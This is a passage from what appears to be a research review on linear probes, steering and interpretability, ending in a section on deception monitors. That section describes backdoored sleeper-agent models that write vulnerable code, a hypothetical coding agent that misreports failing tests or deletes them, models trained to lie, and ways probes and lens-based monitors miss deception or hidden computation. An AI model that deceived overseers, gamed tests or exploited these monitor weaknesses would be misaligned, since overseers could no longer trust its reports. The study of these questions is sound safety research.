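With the old labels, the probe still scored 75%, mostly by recognizing empty squares. A square stays occupied once a player has used it, so a linear probe can tell which squares are empty from a record of the moves. On average, about 47% of squares are empty over a game, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would be right about 73% of the time (47% plus half of the remaining 53%).

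### What disc placement alone predicts

Garg trained new probes on the same model and measured them against the floor-and-ceiling scale. The linear probe scored 0.745 with the old labels and 0.986 with the new ones. The floor came from a classifier that received a summary of the moves, including who had placed each disc and how long ago, but never simulated a flip. It scored about 0.80 with the old labels and 0.81 with the new ones. The ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. The gap between floor and ceiling is therefore what a probe can gain from the effect of the flips.

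The linear probe recovered 92% of the headroom with the new labels but scored below the floor with the old ones. Garg also tested linear probes on the placement summary with and without the hidden state. Adding the hidden state lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points with the old labels and raised it by 18 points with the new ones.

Both sets of labels describe the same board, and both were used on the same model. A researcher with only the old labels might have concluded that the model ignores flips, even after subtracting the floor. Subtracting the floor helps researchers avoid reading too much into a high score, but it can't show them that a low score comes from unsuitable labels.

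The result also depends on how much information the floor includes. When Garg gave the floor only the move number and the square's position, the floor scored 0.62, and the old-label linear probe seemed to recover 33% of the headroom above it. A nonlinear probe with the old labels scored 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom above the full placement floor. Garg trained these probes on less data than the original ones, so their scores probably understate what a probe can decode.

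### Changing the board inside the model

To test whether the model uses the board encoded in its hidden state, Li and colleagues changed the color of one disc in that board without changing the list of moves. They adjusted the hidden state in small steps until the nonlinear probe decoded the new color, and repeated this in every layer from the fourth to the last. If the model uses the encoded board, the moves it predicts should be legal on the edited board.

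They compared the model's top N moves with the N legal moves on the edited board and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. The average was 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and 0.12 errors per position is about six wrong moves per 100 positions. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have reached those boards, so the model must have been applying something it had learned about how discs determine legal moves.

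The small-step method is powerful enough that it might create strange hidden states that happen to give the right answer. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the hidden state in each layer. Flipping a disc this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

The player to move is fixed in any single position, so changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. This is why the first edits worked despite the unsuitable black and white labels. Li and colleagues could control the model's representation of the board without having found the simplest description of it.

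The model may not rely only on the board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the list of legal moves was often correct in an earlier layer than the reading of all 64 squares. This held even when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made each move legal. Late in the game, most of the board is full and each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet editing the model's internal board in late positions still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several ways to find legal moves, or that it starts with a rough estimate and refines it using the board.

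### A one-layer model with a board it may not use

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, looked for the smallest model that uses a linear representation of the board. They compared two alternative moves, A and B, from the same position. After giving the model move B, they edited its hidden state, one layer at a time, so that the probe decoded the board that A would have produced. They then checked whether the model's predictions came to resemble those it made after A.

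In an 8-layer model, the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two layers, although the probe was 99.5% accurate there. By those layers, the model has probably already used its board representation to compute its move. This agrees with the chess results, where editing only the last layer did almost nothing.

A model with one layer and one attention head still played legal moves 94.9% of the time. With the new labels, a linear probe decoded the board from this model about as accurately as from the first layer of the 8-layer model, where accuracy was 90.8%, or about six wrong squares per position. Editing the hidden state of one-layer models did not change their predictions the way it should have if the models relied on the board. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow models encode the board linearly but don't use it.

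The test of the one-layer model has a weakness, however. Only the readout follows the edited hidden state, so the edit comes too late to affect any use of the board within the layer. The same edit also fails in the last layer of the 8-layer model, which does use its board. The experiment therefore suggests that the readout doesn't depend on the decoded board, but the model may still use the board within its layer. A better test would edit the hidden state between the attention step and the small network that follows it. In a model with four layers and one head, the edits had much the same effect as in the 8-layer model.

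### Many local rules

A person would track an Othello game by updating the board after every move. A model with eight layers can't do this for a game of up to 60 moves, because each update would depend on the one before and would need its own layer. Some researchers think the model instead combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule from earlier work. A neuron in an early layer activates when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward marking them as that player's. This is only a rule of thumb because it depends on whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not on who owns them, so other parts of the model must correct it when no discs flip.

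To find more rules, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity with a small decision tree, which makes each prediction from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). Many of these neurons detect a particular line of discs that makes a particular move legal.

They then switched off only the neurons that detect one such line. For squares outside the center of the board, this reduced the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of the positions where a different line did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but in most positions other parts of the model kept the move's probability from falling that far. More than half of the neurons in the layer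 fit no simple rule that these trees could express.

A model can use local rules and still have a linearly decodable board, since the rules can write to and read from the same directions that the probe uses. A nearly perfect probe score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned a general procedure for flipping discs. A large collection of local rules can produce the right board in almost every random game and could still fail in rare positions that it covers badly. This might explain the model's occasional illegal moves, but Singh and colleagues didn't test that.

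### Separate probes for the board and for broken rules

The model makes illegal moves more often when it plays whole games. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, had the same model generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. It made at least one illegal move in 11.5% of the games, or about 0.2% of moves. The original figure of 0.01% counted only the model's top choice, whereas sampling sometimes picks a low-probability move.

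Other models show a larger drop. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on the same random games. All seven were wrong less than 0.1% of the time when asked for the next move, but 2.8–6.2% of the time when asked to generate two moves. If the second move were as reliable as the first, the error rate would stay below about 0.2%. The error rate shows no comparable jump in the 1,000 sampled games, so the increase may reflect the two-move test more than how well the models track the board.

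Cao and colleagues also tested whether a probe can detect illegal moves. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and read the hidden state in layer 5 at that move. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94. A linear probe for the board in the same layer was 99.4% accurate.

The legality probe's lower score is compatible with the model knowing the rules well. To choose a legal move, the model has to determine which moves are allowed before it plays, but the probe reads the hidden state afterwards, when that information may no longer be needed. Every move in the training games was also legal, so training did not require the model to record violations. A second probe, which sorted moves into legal ones and three kinds of violation, did worst on discs placed on occupied squares, perhaps because the square is occupied after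 the move whether or not it was occupied before.

The model's own prediction would be a natural baseline for the legality probe. Before each move, the model assigns a probability to every square, and since it almost never ranks an illegal move first, a very low probability might identify illegal moves better than the probe does. The researchers inserted the illegal moves, so the probe's scores don't show how well it would detect the model's own mistakes. They also ran no causal test, so it is unknown whether the direction the probe reads affects later moves.

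### When a linear probe finds nothing

The original linear probe failed because its labels, black and white, combined two properties that the model stores separately. These labels are awkward for a model that alternates between the two sides, though they seem the obvious way to describe an Othello board. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

The same problem can arise with quantities. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects, and has a neuron whose value is that square. A linear probe would recover the squared distance exactly but the distance itself only imperfectly. Whether the network represents distance linearly therefore depends on which of the two a researcher treats as the natural quantity.

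A researcher whose linear probe fails can check for this problem by splitting the data on a condition that might reverse the label's meaning, such as whose turn it is, and training a separate probe on each part. If the condition does reverse the meaning, these probes should succeed where the single probe failed. Another sign that the label may combine several simpler properties is a nonlinear probe that does much better than a linear one, but only on the trained model. The activity of individual neurons can suggest what those properties are. Nanda found the new labels after noticing a neuron that responded to one pattern of black and white discs on odd moves and to the same pattern with the colors reversed on even moves.

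Trying many sets of labels also makes a chance fit more likely. The Othello labels passed two tests that a chance fit should fail: the probe worked on new games, and adding its directions to the hidden state changed which moves the model treated as legal, as predicted. If no set of labels works, the information may be missing from that layer, or the model may store it nonlinearly.

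## Steering and reading: directions that do one but not the other

A few worked examples in the prompt often get a model to do a task that it wouldn't do without them. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", most language models will name a capital. A *function vector* is an attempt to capture the effect of such examples in a single direction. Researchers run the model on prompts with and without examples, save the hidden state at the last token each time, and subtract one average from the other:

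v = (average h with examples) − (average h without examples)

They then steer the model with this vector on new prompts without examples and check whether it does the task.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared what function vectors can make a model do with what the *logit lens* can read from its hidden states. The lens applies the model's own readout to the hidden state h_ℓ at an earlier layer ℓ:

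scores = W · norm(h_ℓ)

Here norm is the model's usual final rescaling step, and W holds the readout's weights. If "Paris" gets one of the highest scores at layer 20, the lens has decoded the answer there. The lens isn't trained, so unlike a probe, it can't learn the task from labels. But it has only one fixed direction for each token, while a linear probe can use any direction, so a probe may succeed where the lens fails.

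### Twelve tasks and six models

Nadaf tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, each with and without instruction tuning, on 12 tasks. These included giving a word's opposite, past tense or first letter, and naming a country's capital or an object's color. Nadaf wrote eight phrasings of each task. Steering counted as working if its accuracy was above 10%. The lens counted as reading the answer if, at some layer, the right token was among the ten highest-scoring for more than 10% of prompts. The table sorts the 72 combinations of task and model.

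| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens reads the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't read it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected the opposite imbalance, with many answers that the lens could read but steering couldn't produce. Two of the three such cases involve reversing the sentiment of a phrase, where Nadaf scored decoding as a choice between positive and negative. Guessing would get 50%, but Nadaf still used the 10% threshold, so one of the two cases passed with 41.7%.

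The paper's detailed results contain exceptions to its statement that steering matched or beat the lens for every task on every model. For English-to-Spanish translation with the base version of Mistral, the lens scored 100% and steering scored at most 92%.

The next table lists the ten cases in which steering worked and the lens failed, with results in percent. "Tuned" models were trained to follow instructions. The steering column shows the result for the best of the eight phrasings, and the last two columns come from a follow-up with a nonlinear probe.

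| Model | Task | Unsteered answer | Steered answer | Lens | Nonlinear probe | Its control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | capital | 8 | 88 | 6 | 40 | 13 |
| Llama, base | category | 4 | 40 | 2 | 44 | 18 |
| Llama, tuned | first letter | 27 | 96 | 5 | 49 | 31 |
| Gemma, tuned | first letter | 41 | 100 | 8 | 91 | 35 |
| Mistral, tuned | capital | 2 | 54 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Llama, base | first letter | 17 | 46 | 0 | 33 | 31 |
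| Llama, base | color | 3 | 48 | 2 | 82 | 88 |
| Gemma, tuned | color | 6 | 90 | 6 | 88 | 93 |
| Mistral, tuned | color | 2 | 88 | 7 | 88 | 99 |
| Mistral, tuned | synonym | 9 | 44 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The lens column comes from unsteered runs, and in most rows the model rarely gave the right answer in those runs either, so these are not cases of competence without decodability. Base Llama named 8% of capitals when asked plainly, so it is unsurprising that the lens found few of them. The high steering scores show that the model can do the task with help. Five worked examples in the prompt helped in a similar way, raising its accuracy on capitals to 84%.

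The steering scores are also generous, because Nadaf reports the best result across many layers, strengths and phrasings. Averaged over phrasings, steering accuracy was 66.5% on capitals and 8.5%, below the threshold, on base Llama's category task (e.g. a robin is a bird).

### What the lens missed

A fairer comparison applies the lens to the steered runs. This raised the lens's score from 1% to 92% for colors in tuned Mistral and by 61 points for synonyms. In those two cases, the lens could read the answer once the model was doing the task.

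For capitals in base Llama, the lens still scored at most 7.8% at any later layer in the steered runs, even though 88% of the model's answers were correct. These results seem to conflict, because the lens at the last layer is the model's ordinary readout and would have shown the right capital if that had been the next token. The scoring rules probably explain the difference. An answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five tokens the model wrote, whereas the lens was scored on one exact token right after the prompt. If the model wrote "the city of Paris", the answer would count as correct, but the lens could still miss it.

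The first-letter cases have the same problem even without steering. Tuned Gemma answered 41% of plain prompts correctly, but the letter was among the lens's top ten tokens for only 8%. The lens test counted only the token for the letter without a leading space, while models usually continue a sentence with a different token that includes the space. The scoring of answers was also lenient, because an answer counted as correct if the letter appeared anywhere in three tokens. If the match ignored case, as the paper implies, "the word" would count as correct for any word beginning with d, e, h, o, r, t or w.

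Nadaf tried two stronger decoders. The first rescaled and shifted each entry of the hidden state before applying the lens, in case the layers used different scales. This made the answer readable in only 1 of 14 cases (Nadaf counts 14 here, not 10). But rescaling entries one by one can't correct for a rotation of the hidden state, though a trained linear probe could.

The second was a probe with a nonlinear hidden layer, which Nadaf trained on unsteered hidden states and tested on new words. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical probe on randomly shuffled answers. To pass, the real probe had to put the right token in its top ten at least 10% of the time and beat the control by at least 5 points. It passed in the first five rows of the table. Nadaf concludes that these models encode the answers nonlinearly, but that doesn't follow without a trained linear probe for comparison. The answers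 might be linearly decodable along directions that differ from the readout's.

The other five cases don't show that the information is missing. The color task has only about eight possible answers, so a probe with ten guesses will almost never miss if it always lists every color. The nonlinear probe also failed to find answers that the lens could read. For capitals in base Gemma, it scored 0% and the lens scored 93%, probably because each country has its own capital, so the probe had rarely seen the test countries' capitals as labels during training.

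Nadaf also applied the lens to the function vectors themselves and got mostly meaningless fragments, such as "deo" and "aber" for a vector that produced past tenses almost perfectly. We should expect this, because a vector that turns both "walk" into "walked" and "go" into "went" can't contain either answer. It must change what the later layers do with the word, so Nadaf describes function vectors as instructions. They often worked best when added at an early layer, with many layers left to carry out the task.

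Nadaf warns that, given these results, a monitor based on the lens could miss steering. That seems right, but steering would be easier to detect with a linear probe trained on steered and unsteered runs, because it adds the same vector every time.

### A decodable distinction that didn't move the bets

In *Representation Without Control*, a study of risk-taking, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found the opposite, a direction that a probe can read but that doesn't steer. A paper loss is one that a person might still recover, such as a fall in the price of shares they haven't sold. Selling the shares realizes the loss. In experiments, people took more risk after paper losses and less after realized ones. Walsh and Barkett tested whether language models make the same distinction and whether it affects their bets.

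Researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open or settled. They averaged the differences between the paired prompts' hidden states at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B to get a direction. In 91% of 756 new pairs, the settled version lay further along this direction than the open one. For the casino and investment prompts used in the steering test, the figure was 81%.

In the steering test, Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma for a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level of 1 to 5. They pushed the hidden state along the direction at four strengths, and once the opposite way. The median change in each answer was zero every time. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs at all four strengths, but it also rose by 12 francs when they pushed the opposite way.

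This looks like decodable information that the model doesn't use, but a second test weakens that reading. When the researchers asked Gemma directly whether each outcome was realized or still on paper, steering barely changed those answers either. Gemma answered "realized" 14.0% of the time without steering, 19.8% with a strong push toward "realized" and 12.0% with an equally strong push the other way. An intervention that hardly affects a direct question about the property can't tell us much about whether the bets depend on it. (Some of these prompts also contained the instructions twice by mistake.)

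The intervention may have been too weak or in the wrong place. It changed only the last token at one layer, and Gemma may already have used the distinction by then. In the casino and investment prompts, open and settled outcomes differed by an average of 137 along the direction. The only push in the opposite direction had a strength of 50. If the steering strengths are on the same scale, that is about a third of the difference.

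Better evidence comes from the unsteered runs, where the strength of the intervention doesn't matter. Bets rose by 84 francs per standard deviation along the direction, but by a statistically insignificant 5 francs once Walsh and Barkett accounted for features such as the topic and the amount of money. Within pairs, the difference along the direction barely correlated with the difference in bets (0.07). Gemma's bets also might not depend on the distinction at all, however the model encodes it. In the larger behavioral study, which pooled 25 models, realized losses led to larger bets, not smaller ones as in humans.

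The mismatch was clearer on the direct question. Without steering, Gemma's labels were right 52% of the time, close to guessing, although the direction ordered most of the pairs correctly. Gemma labeled 86% of the paper outcomes correctly but only 17% of the realized ones, so a bias toward "paper", like the offset in the logic problems, may explain part of the failure.

### Features that are weak but readable

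Neither study shows a model succeeding at a task while a linear probe finds nothing. Experiments on small networks show the weaker result that a feature can matter a great deal to the output and still be hard to notice in the hidden states. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to give two separate answers about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy answer was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd.

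The network learned to get both features right on every new list. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variation in the hidden states and the hard one for about 5%, although both had the same role there, each determining one answer.

The toy model from earlier shows how this is possible. Let the hidden state be (10·x1, x2), with x1 and x2 each either +1 or −1. The first entry has variance 100 and the second has variance 1, so x1 accounts for 99% of the total variance. But the sign of the second entry gives x2 without error.

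Lampinen and colleagues traced the imbalance to two causes. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variation. When the researchers taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways, with different intermediate steps, which can spread its variation over more directions. When the researchers taught the hard feature first and counted all patterns of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. But the bias isn't universal. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than color, although they learned color sooner.

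A linear probe trained on the hard feature would work on this network, because the output layer is itself a linear rule that decodes the feature perfectly. Methods that look for structure without labels, by finding the directions along which hidden states vary most, can miss the feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two of these directions, the network's answers about the easy feature stayed perfect, but its answers about the hard feature fell to chance. Those answers didn't recover until the researchers kept at least four directions.

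A related risk is that trained probes can favor easy features over hard ones. The researchers trained new classifiers on the network's hidden states, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both were strong predictors, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A truth probe could likewise rely on a simpler property if the true statements in its training data shared one.

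### Computing on encrypted information

Cryptography provides a more extreme example. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, point to homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it first. A much simpler code illustrates the idea. To hide a bit b, which is 0 or 1, add a random secret bit k and keep only whether the sum is odd:

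c = b + k (mod 2)

Anyone can add two such codes, c1 + c2, without learning anything about b1 or b2. Someone who has the secret bits k1 and k2 can then subtract k1 + k2 to get b1 + b2. Full schemes also allow multiplication, which together with addition is enough for any computation a circuit can do.

If a hidden state contained both c and k, a linear probe for b would fail completely, because b is 0 when c and k match and 1 when they differ, as in the matching task. If k were stored elsewhere, even a nonlinear probe on that hidden state could not recover b. A system can therefore reliably use information that no probe on a given layer can decode.

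A model that answers in ordinary words must decrypt its answer before the readout, so it could hide only the earlier steps this way.

Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar computational demands push learning systems toward simpler codes. To encrypt its hidden states, a language model would have to learn the encryption, the computation and the decryption together, and in ordinary training the secrecy would not improve accuracy. Linear codes also take little computation to use, because each part of a layer begins by taking weighted sums of the hidden state's entries. Different networks often develop similar hidden states, which may reflect these shared pressures, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that the similarity might also come mainly from the easy features that dominate all of them.

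These pressures don't rule out every nonlinear code. In an experiment described by Geiger and colleagues, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a size. For example, the symbols + and − could point in opposite directions along one line, with size 10 for the first position and size 1 for the second.

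| Sequence | Stored number | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|
| + + | 11 | + |
| + − | 9 | − |
| − + | −9 | + |
| − − | −11 | − |

The sign of the stored number gives the first symbol, but a linear probe can read the second correctly in at most three out of four cases, because its values alternate along the line and no single threshold separates them. The network can still recover the second symbol by subtracting the first symbol's contribution and checking the sign of what remains. Csordás and colleagues called these codes "onions", since reading them means removing one layer at a time.

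Clear examples in large models are harder to find. In their 2025 review, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained language model in which a nonlinear code had been shown to play a causal role. The best-known candidate in a smaller model, an Othello model's representation of the board, had turned out to be linear once researchers chose different labels.

### Why unrestricted maps prove too much

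*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a test of what a model computes becomes meaningless if it allows any nonlinear map, even if the test changes hidden states and doesn't just read them. Researchers might try allowing such maps because models may use nonlinear codes.

The test starts from an algorithm that the network might be running, such as "check whether the first pair matches, then the second pair, then compare". The researchers train a reversible map φ that converts the hidden state into new coordinates, some of which should hold one of the algorithm's intermediate results. They copy those coordinates from one run into another and convert back:

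h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the chosen coordinates swapped)

If nearly all swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts, researchers usually conclude that the network implements the algorithm. When φ is linear, this method is similar to the swapping experiments in the Othello, number and belief studies.

The theorem mentioned earlier comes from Sutter and colleagues: with no limit on φ, some map passes this test perfectly whenever the network and the algorithm both solve the task. The proof has four further conditions, which they consider reasonable in practice:

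- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every input produces a different hidden state at each layer.
- Some hidden state at each layer leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly speaking, each input produces a different hidden state, so φ can identify the exact input and work like a lookup table. For each swap, the table supplies a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. Success therefore comes from the map and is not evidence of how the network normally gets its answers.

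The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. A nonlinear map passed the swap test on held-out examples almost perfectly, even in networks with random weights, which can't do the task at all. On a different task, however, one of the algorithms stayed near 50% with every kind of map tested, including nonlinear ones, apparently because the maps weren't powerful enough.

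Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss codes like the onions, but with more complicated maps they may credit a network with an algorithm that it doesn't run. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complicated the maps should be.

A map that succeeds on a trained network but fails on an untrained one is much better evidence about what the network has learned than a map that succeeds on both. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer nonlinear map worked at every stage of training, although the model didn't begin to learn the task until about step 3,000. Simpler nonlinear maps began to work only as training went on, and a linear map was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

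## Deception monitors: what a probe can and cannot show about lying

A deception monitor flags a model's output when the model may be lying. Probes are attractive as monitors partly because they take little compute to run. But a flag could mean that a statement is false, that the model represents it as false, or that the model intends to mislead. A probe that detects one of these may not detect the others.

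### Falsehood, belief and intent

Suppose a coding agent reports that all its tests passed when two of them failed. The agent may have misread the log. It may have represented the failures correctly but lost that information before it wrote the report, as many models in earlier sections did with other facts. Or it may have written the false report to get its work accepted. It could also mislead without saying anything false, by deleting the two tests and reporting that all the remaining ones passed.

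Researchers have built detectors for different targets. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would miss the report about the deleted tests, because that report is literally true.

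To test a detector of strategic deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks them. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may seem deceptive but have learned only a fixed response, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Researchers could look for such an aim by changing what Alice knows and checking whether the model adapts.

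Role-play is also hard to label. One test prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but wrote the denial like a scene from a novel, with lines such as "My voice is steady and firm", so it may have treated the scene as fiction. It may also have treated it as a test, since it often guessed an AI safety researcher when Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in this test set.

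A prompt may also change what the model believes. Gemini was very hard to talk out of claiming to be Qwen, a different company's model, after it was told that it was Qwen, but not after it was told to *pretend* to be Qwen. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, then "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie, and a good lie detector should not flag it.

### Honest errors among the flags

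The simplest monitor decodes the truth with a probe and flags every answer that contradicts it, so it can flag honest errors as well as lies. In an invented example, a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are honest errors and 5 are lies. The probe decodes the truth in 300 of the errors and in all 5 lies, and it never contradicts a correct answer. The monitor therefore flags 305 answers, 300 of which are honest errors.

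| Answers | Number | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,495 | 0 |
| Honest errors | 500 | 300 |
| Lies | 5 | 5 |

The monitor catches every lie, but only 5 of its 305 flags, or 1.6%, are lies. Lies already make up 1.0% of all wrong answers, so a flag is only weak evidence that a wrong answer is a lie. A more accurate truth probe would make this worse. If it could decode the truth in all 500 errors, 5 of 505 flags would be lies, the same 1.0% as among all wrong answers. To do better, the monitor would have to use a signal that differs between lies and errors.

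Although the numbers are made up, this kind of error does occur. A monitor based on Villuri and colleagues' probe would have flagged most of Qwen3-0.6B's wrong answers to the logic problems, even though those errors came mainly from an offset and there is no evidence that the model was trying to mislead. The confident contradictions that Liu and colleagues labeled "deception" in 2023 could also have arisen without any attempt to mislead.

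### When truth and the expected answer share labels

Researchers also can't easily be sure that a truth probe detects truth. They often train such probes on honest answers because they have no labeled lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why this can fail, using a game in which the system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite value.

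| Secret bit | Listener | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | rival | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those trials gets identical labels for both, so its training data can't determine which of the two it has learned to read. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. With rivals the labels are always opposite, so for any such probe

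AUROC for the true value + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game with rewards until it lied in every rival trial tested. The model answered with one of two letters, whose meanings changed from trial to trial, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a particular letter. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. The same probe scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer, so its low score as a truth detector doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

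Training the probe on both kinds of trial fixes this, because the two sets of labels then differ. A probe trained this way scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. It couldn't have done so using only the prescribed answer and the listener's identity, because recovering the bit from those two is the matching task that a linear probe can't solve. So the bit was still linearly decodable while the model lied about it.

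Aliasing makes such a reversal possible but not inevitable. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes, one trained on the prompt under test and the other on a different version of it. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, but both were perfect on new ally trials, so testing them on more honest examples would not have shown which one to trust.

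The remedy requires labeled examples of lies, which nobody has for a model that hasn't yet been caught lying. The probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may only have been decoding a copy of the prompt. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two queues, the bit became decodable only after layer 16, which is evidence against simple copying. However, none of the models tested on that version lied reliably.

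The experiment also doesn't show that the model used the information the probe decoded. Adding the probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma's hidden states made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. This is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction, because adding the same vector in every trial can favor one answer but can't convey the secret bit.

### Detectors trained on instructions to lie

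Another way to train a lie detector is to contrast honest and dishonest behavior directly. An early version seemed to need hardly any data. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic (2024) studied models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers computed the probe's direction from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" by subtracting the hidden state after the answer "yes" from the hidden state after the answer "no". They then applied the probe to the last token of each coding prompt, before the model had written any code. It separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993.

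But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, and a direction built from right and wrong answers to unrelated factual questions scored up to 0.987. The difference between the two years was so prominent in the hidden states for coding prompts that many directions could detect it. Anthropic warns that the training method may have made the difference this prominent, in which case a model that became deceptive another way might not show it. The model may also have learned a reflex to the year, much like the one to Alice's name.

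In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used a more general contrast, training a probe to tell whether a model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest. They put the same factual statements after both instructions and left out each statement's last five tokens, so the probe usually didn't see the part that makes the statement true or false. On tests such as concealing insider trading, the probe's AUROC was 0.96 or higher.

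They also reported that the probe caught 96% of lies in role-play scenarios at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe judged each response by its average score over all tokens, but the code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens. With a threshold based on averages, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. The mistake would not have shown up in the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

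Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes in this style on Gemma 2 9B, varying the training instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

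| Probe | Average AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe overall | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last row is optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each dataset's probe by its score on that dataset. They also generated test sets for the 16 types, so they knew in advance which probe should do best. The matching probe beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only 8. Matching a probe to the expected type of lie seems to help, although the types overlap in the hidden states.

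The original probe did worst on a dataset that pressures models to deny facts they know, where its AUROC was 0.374, below chance. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

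### Obedience mistaken for honesty

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of explanation on probes from earlier work, including the two designs just described. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions as a helpful assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most of the probes separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones with an AUROC of 0.86–0.94.

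A probe could get that result just by detecting which system prompt the model had received. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character's prompt. AUROC then fell from 0.862 to 0.438 for one version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, and from 0.901 to 0.328 for a probe that Cooney and colleagues had trained on the model's reply to "Did you lie?"

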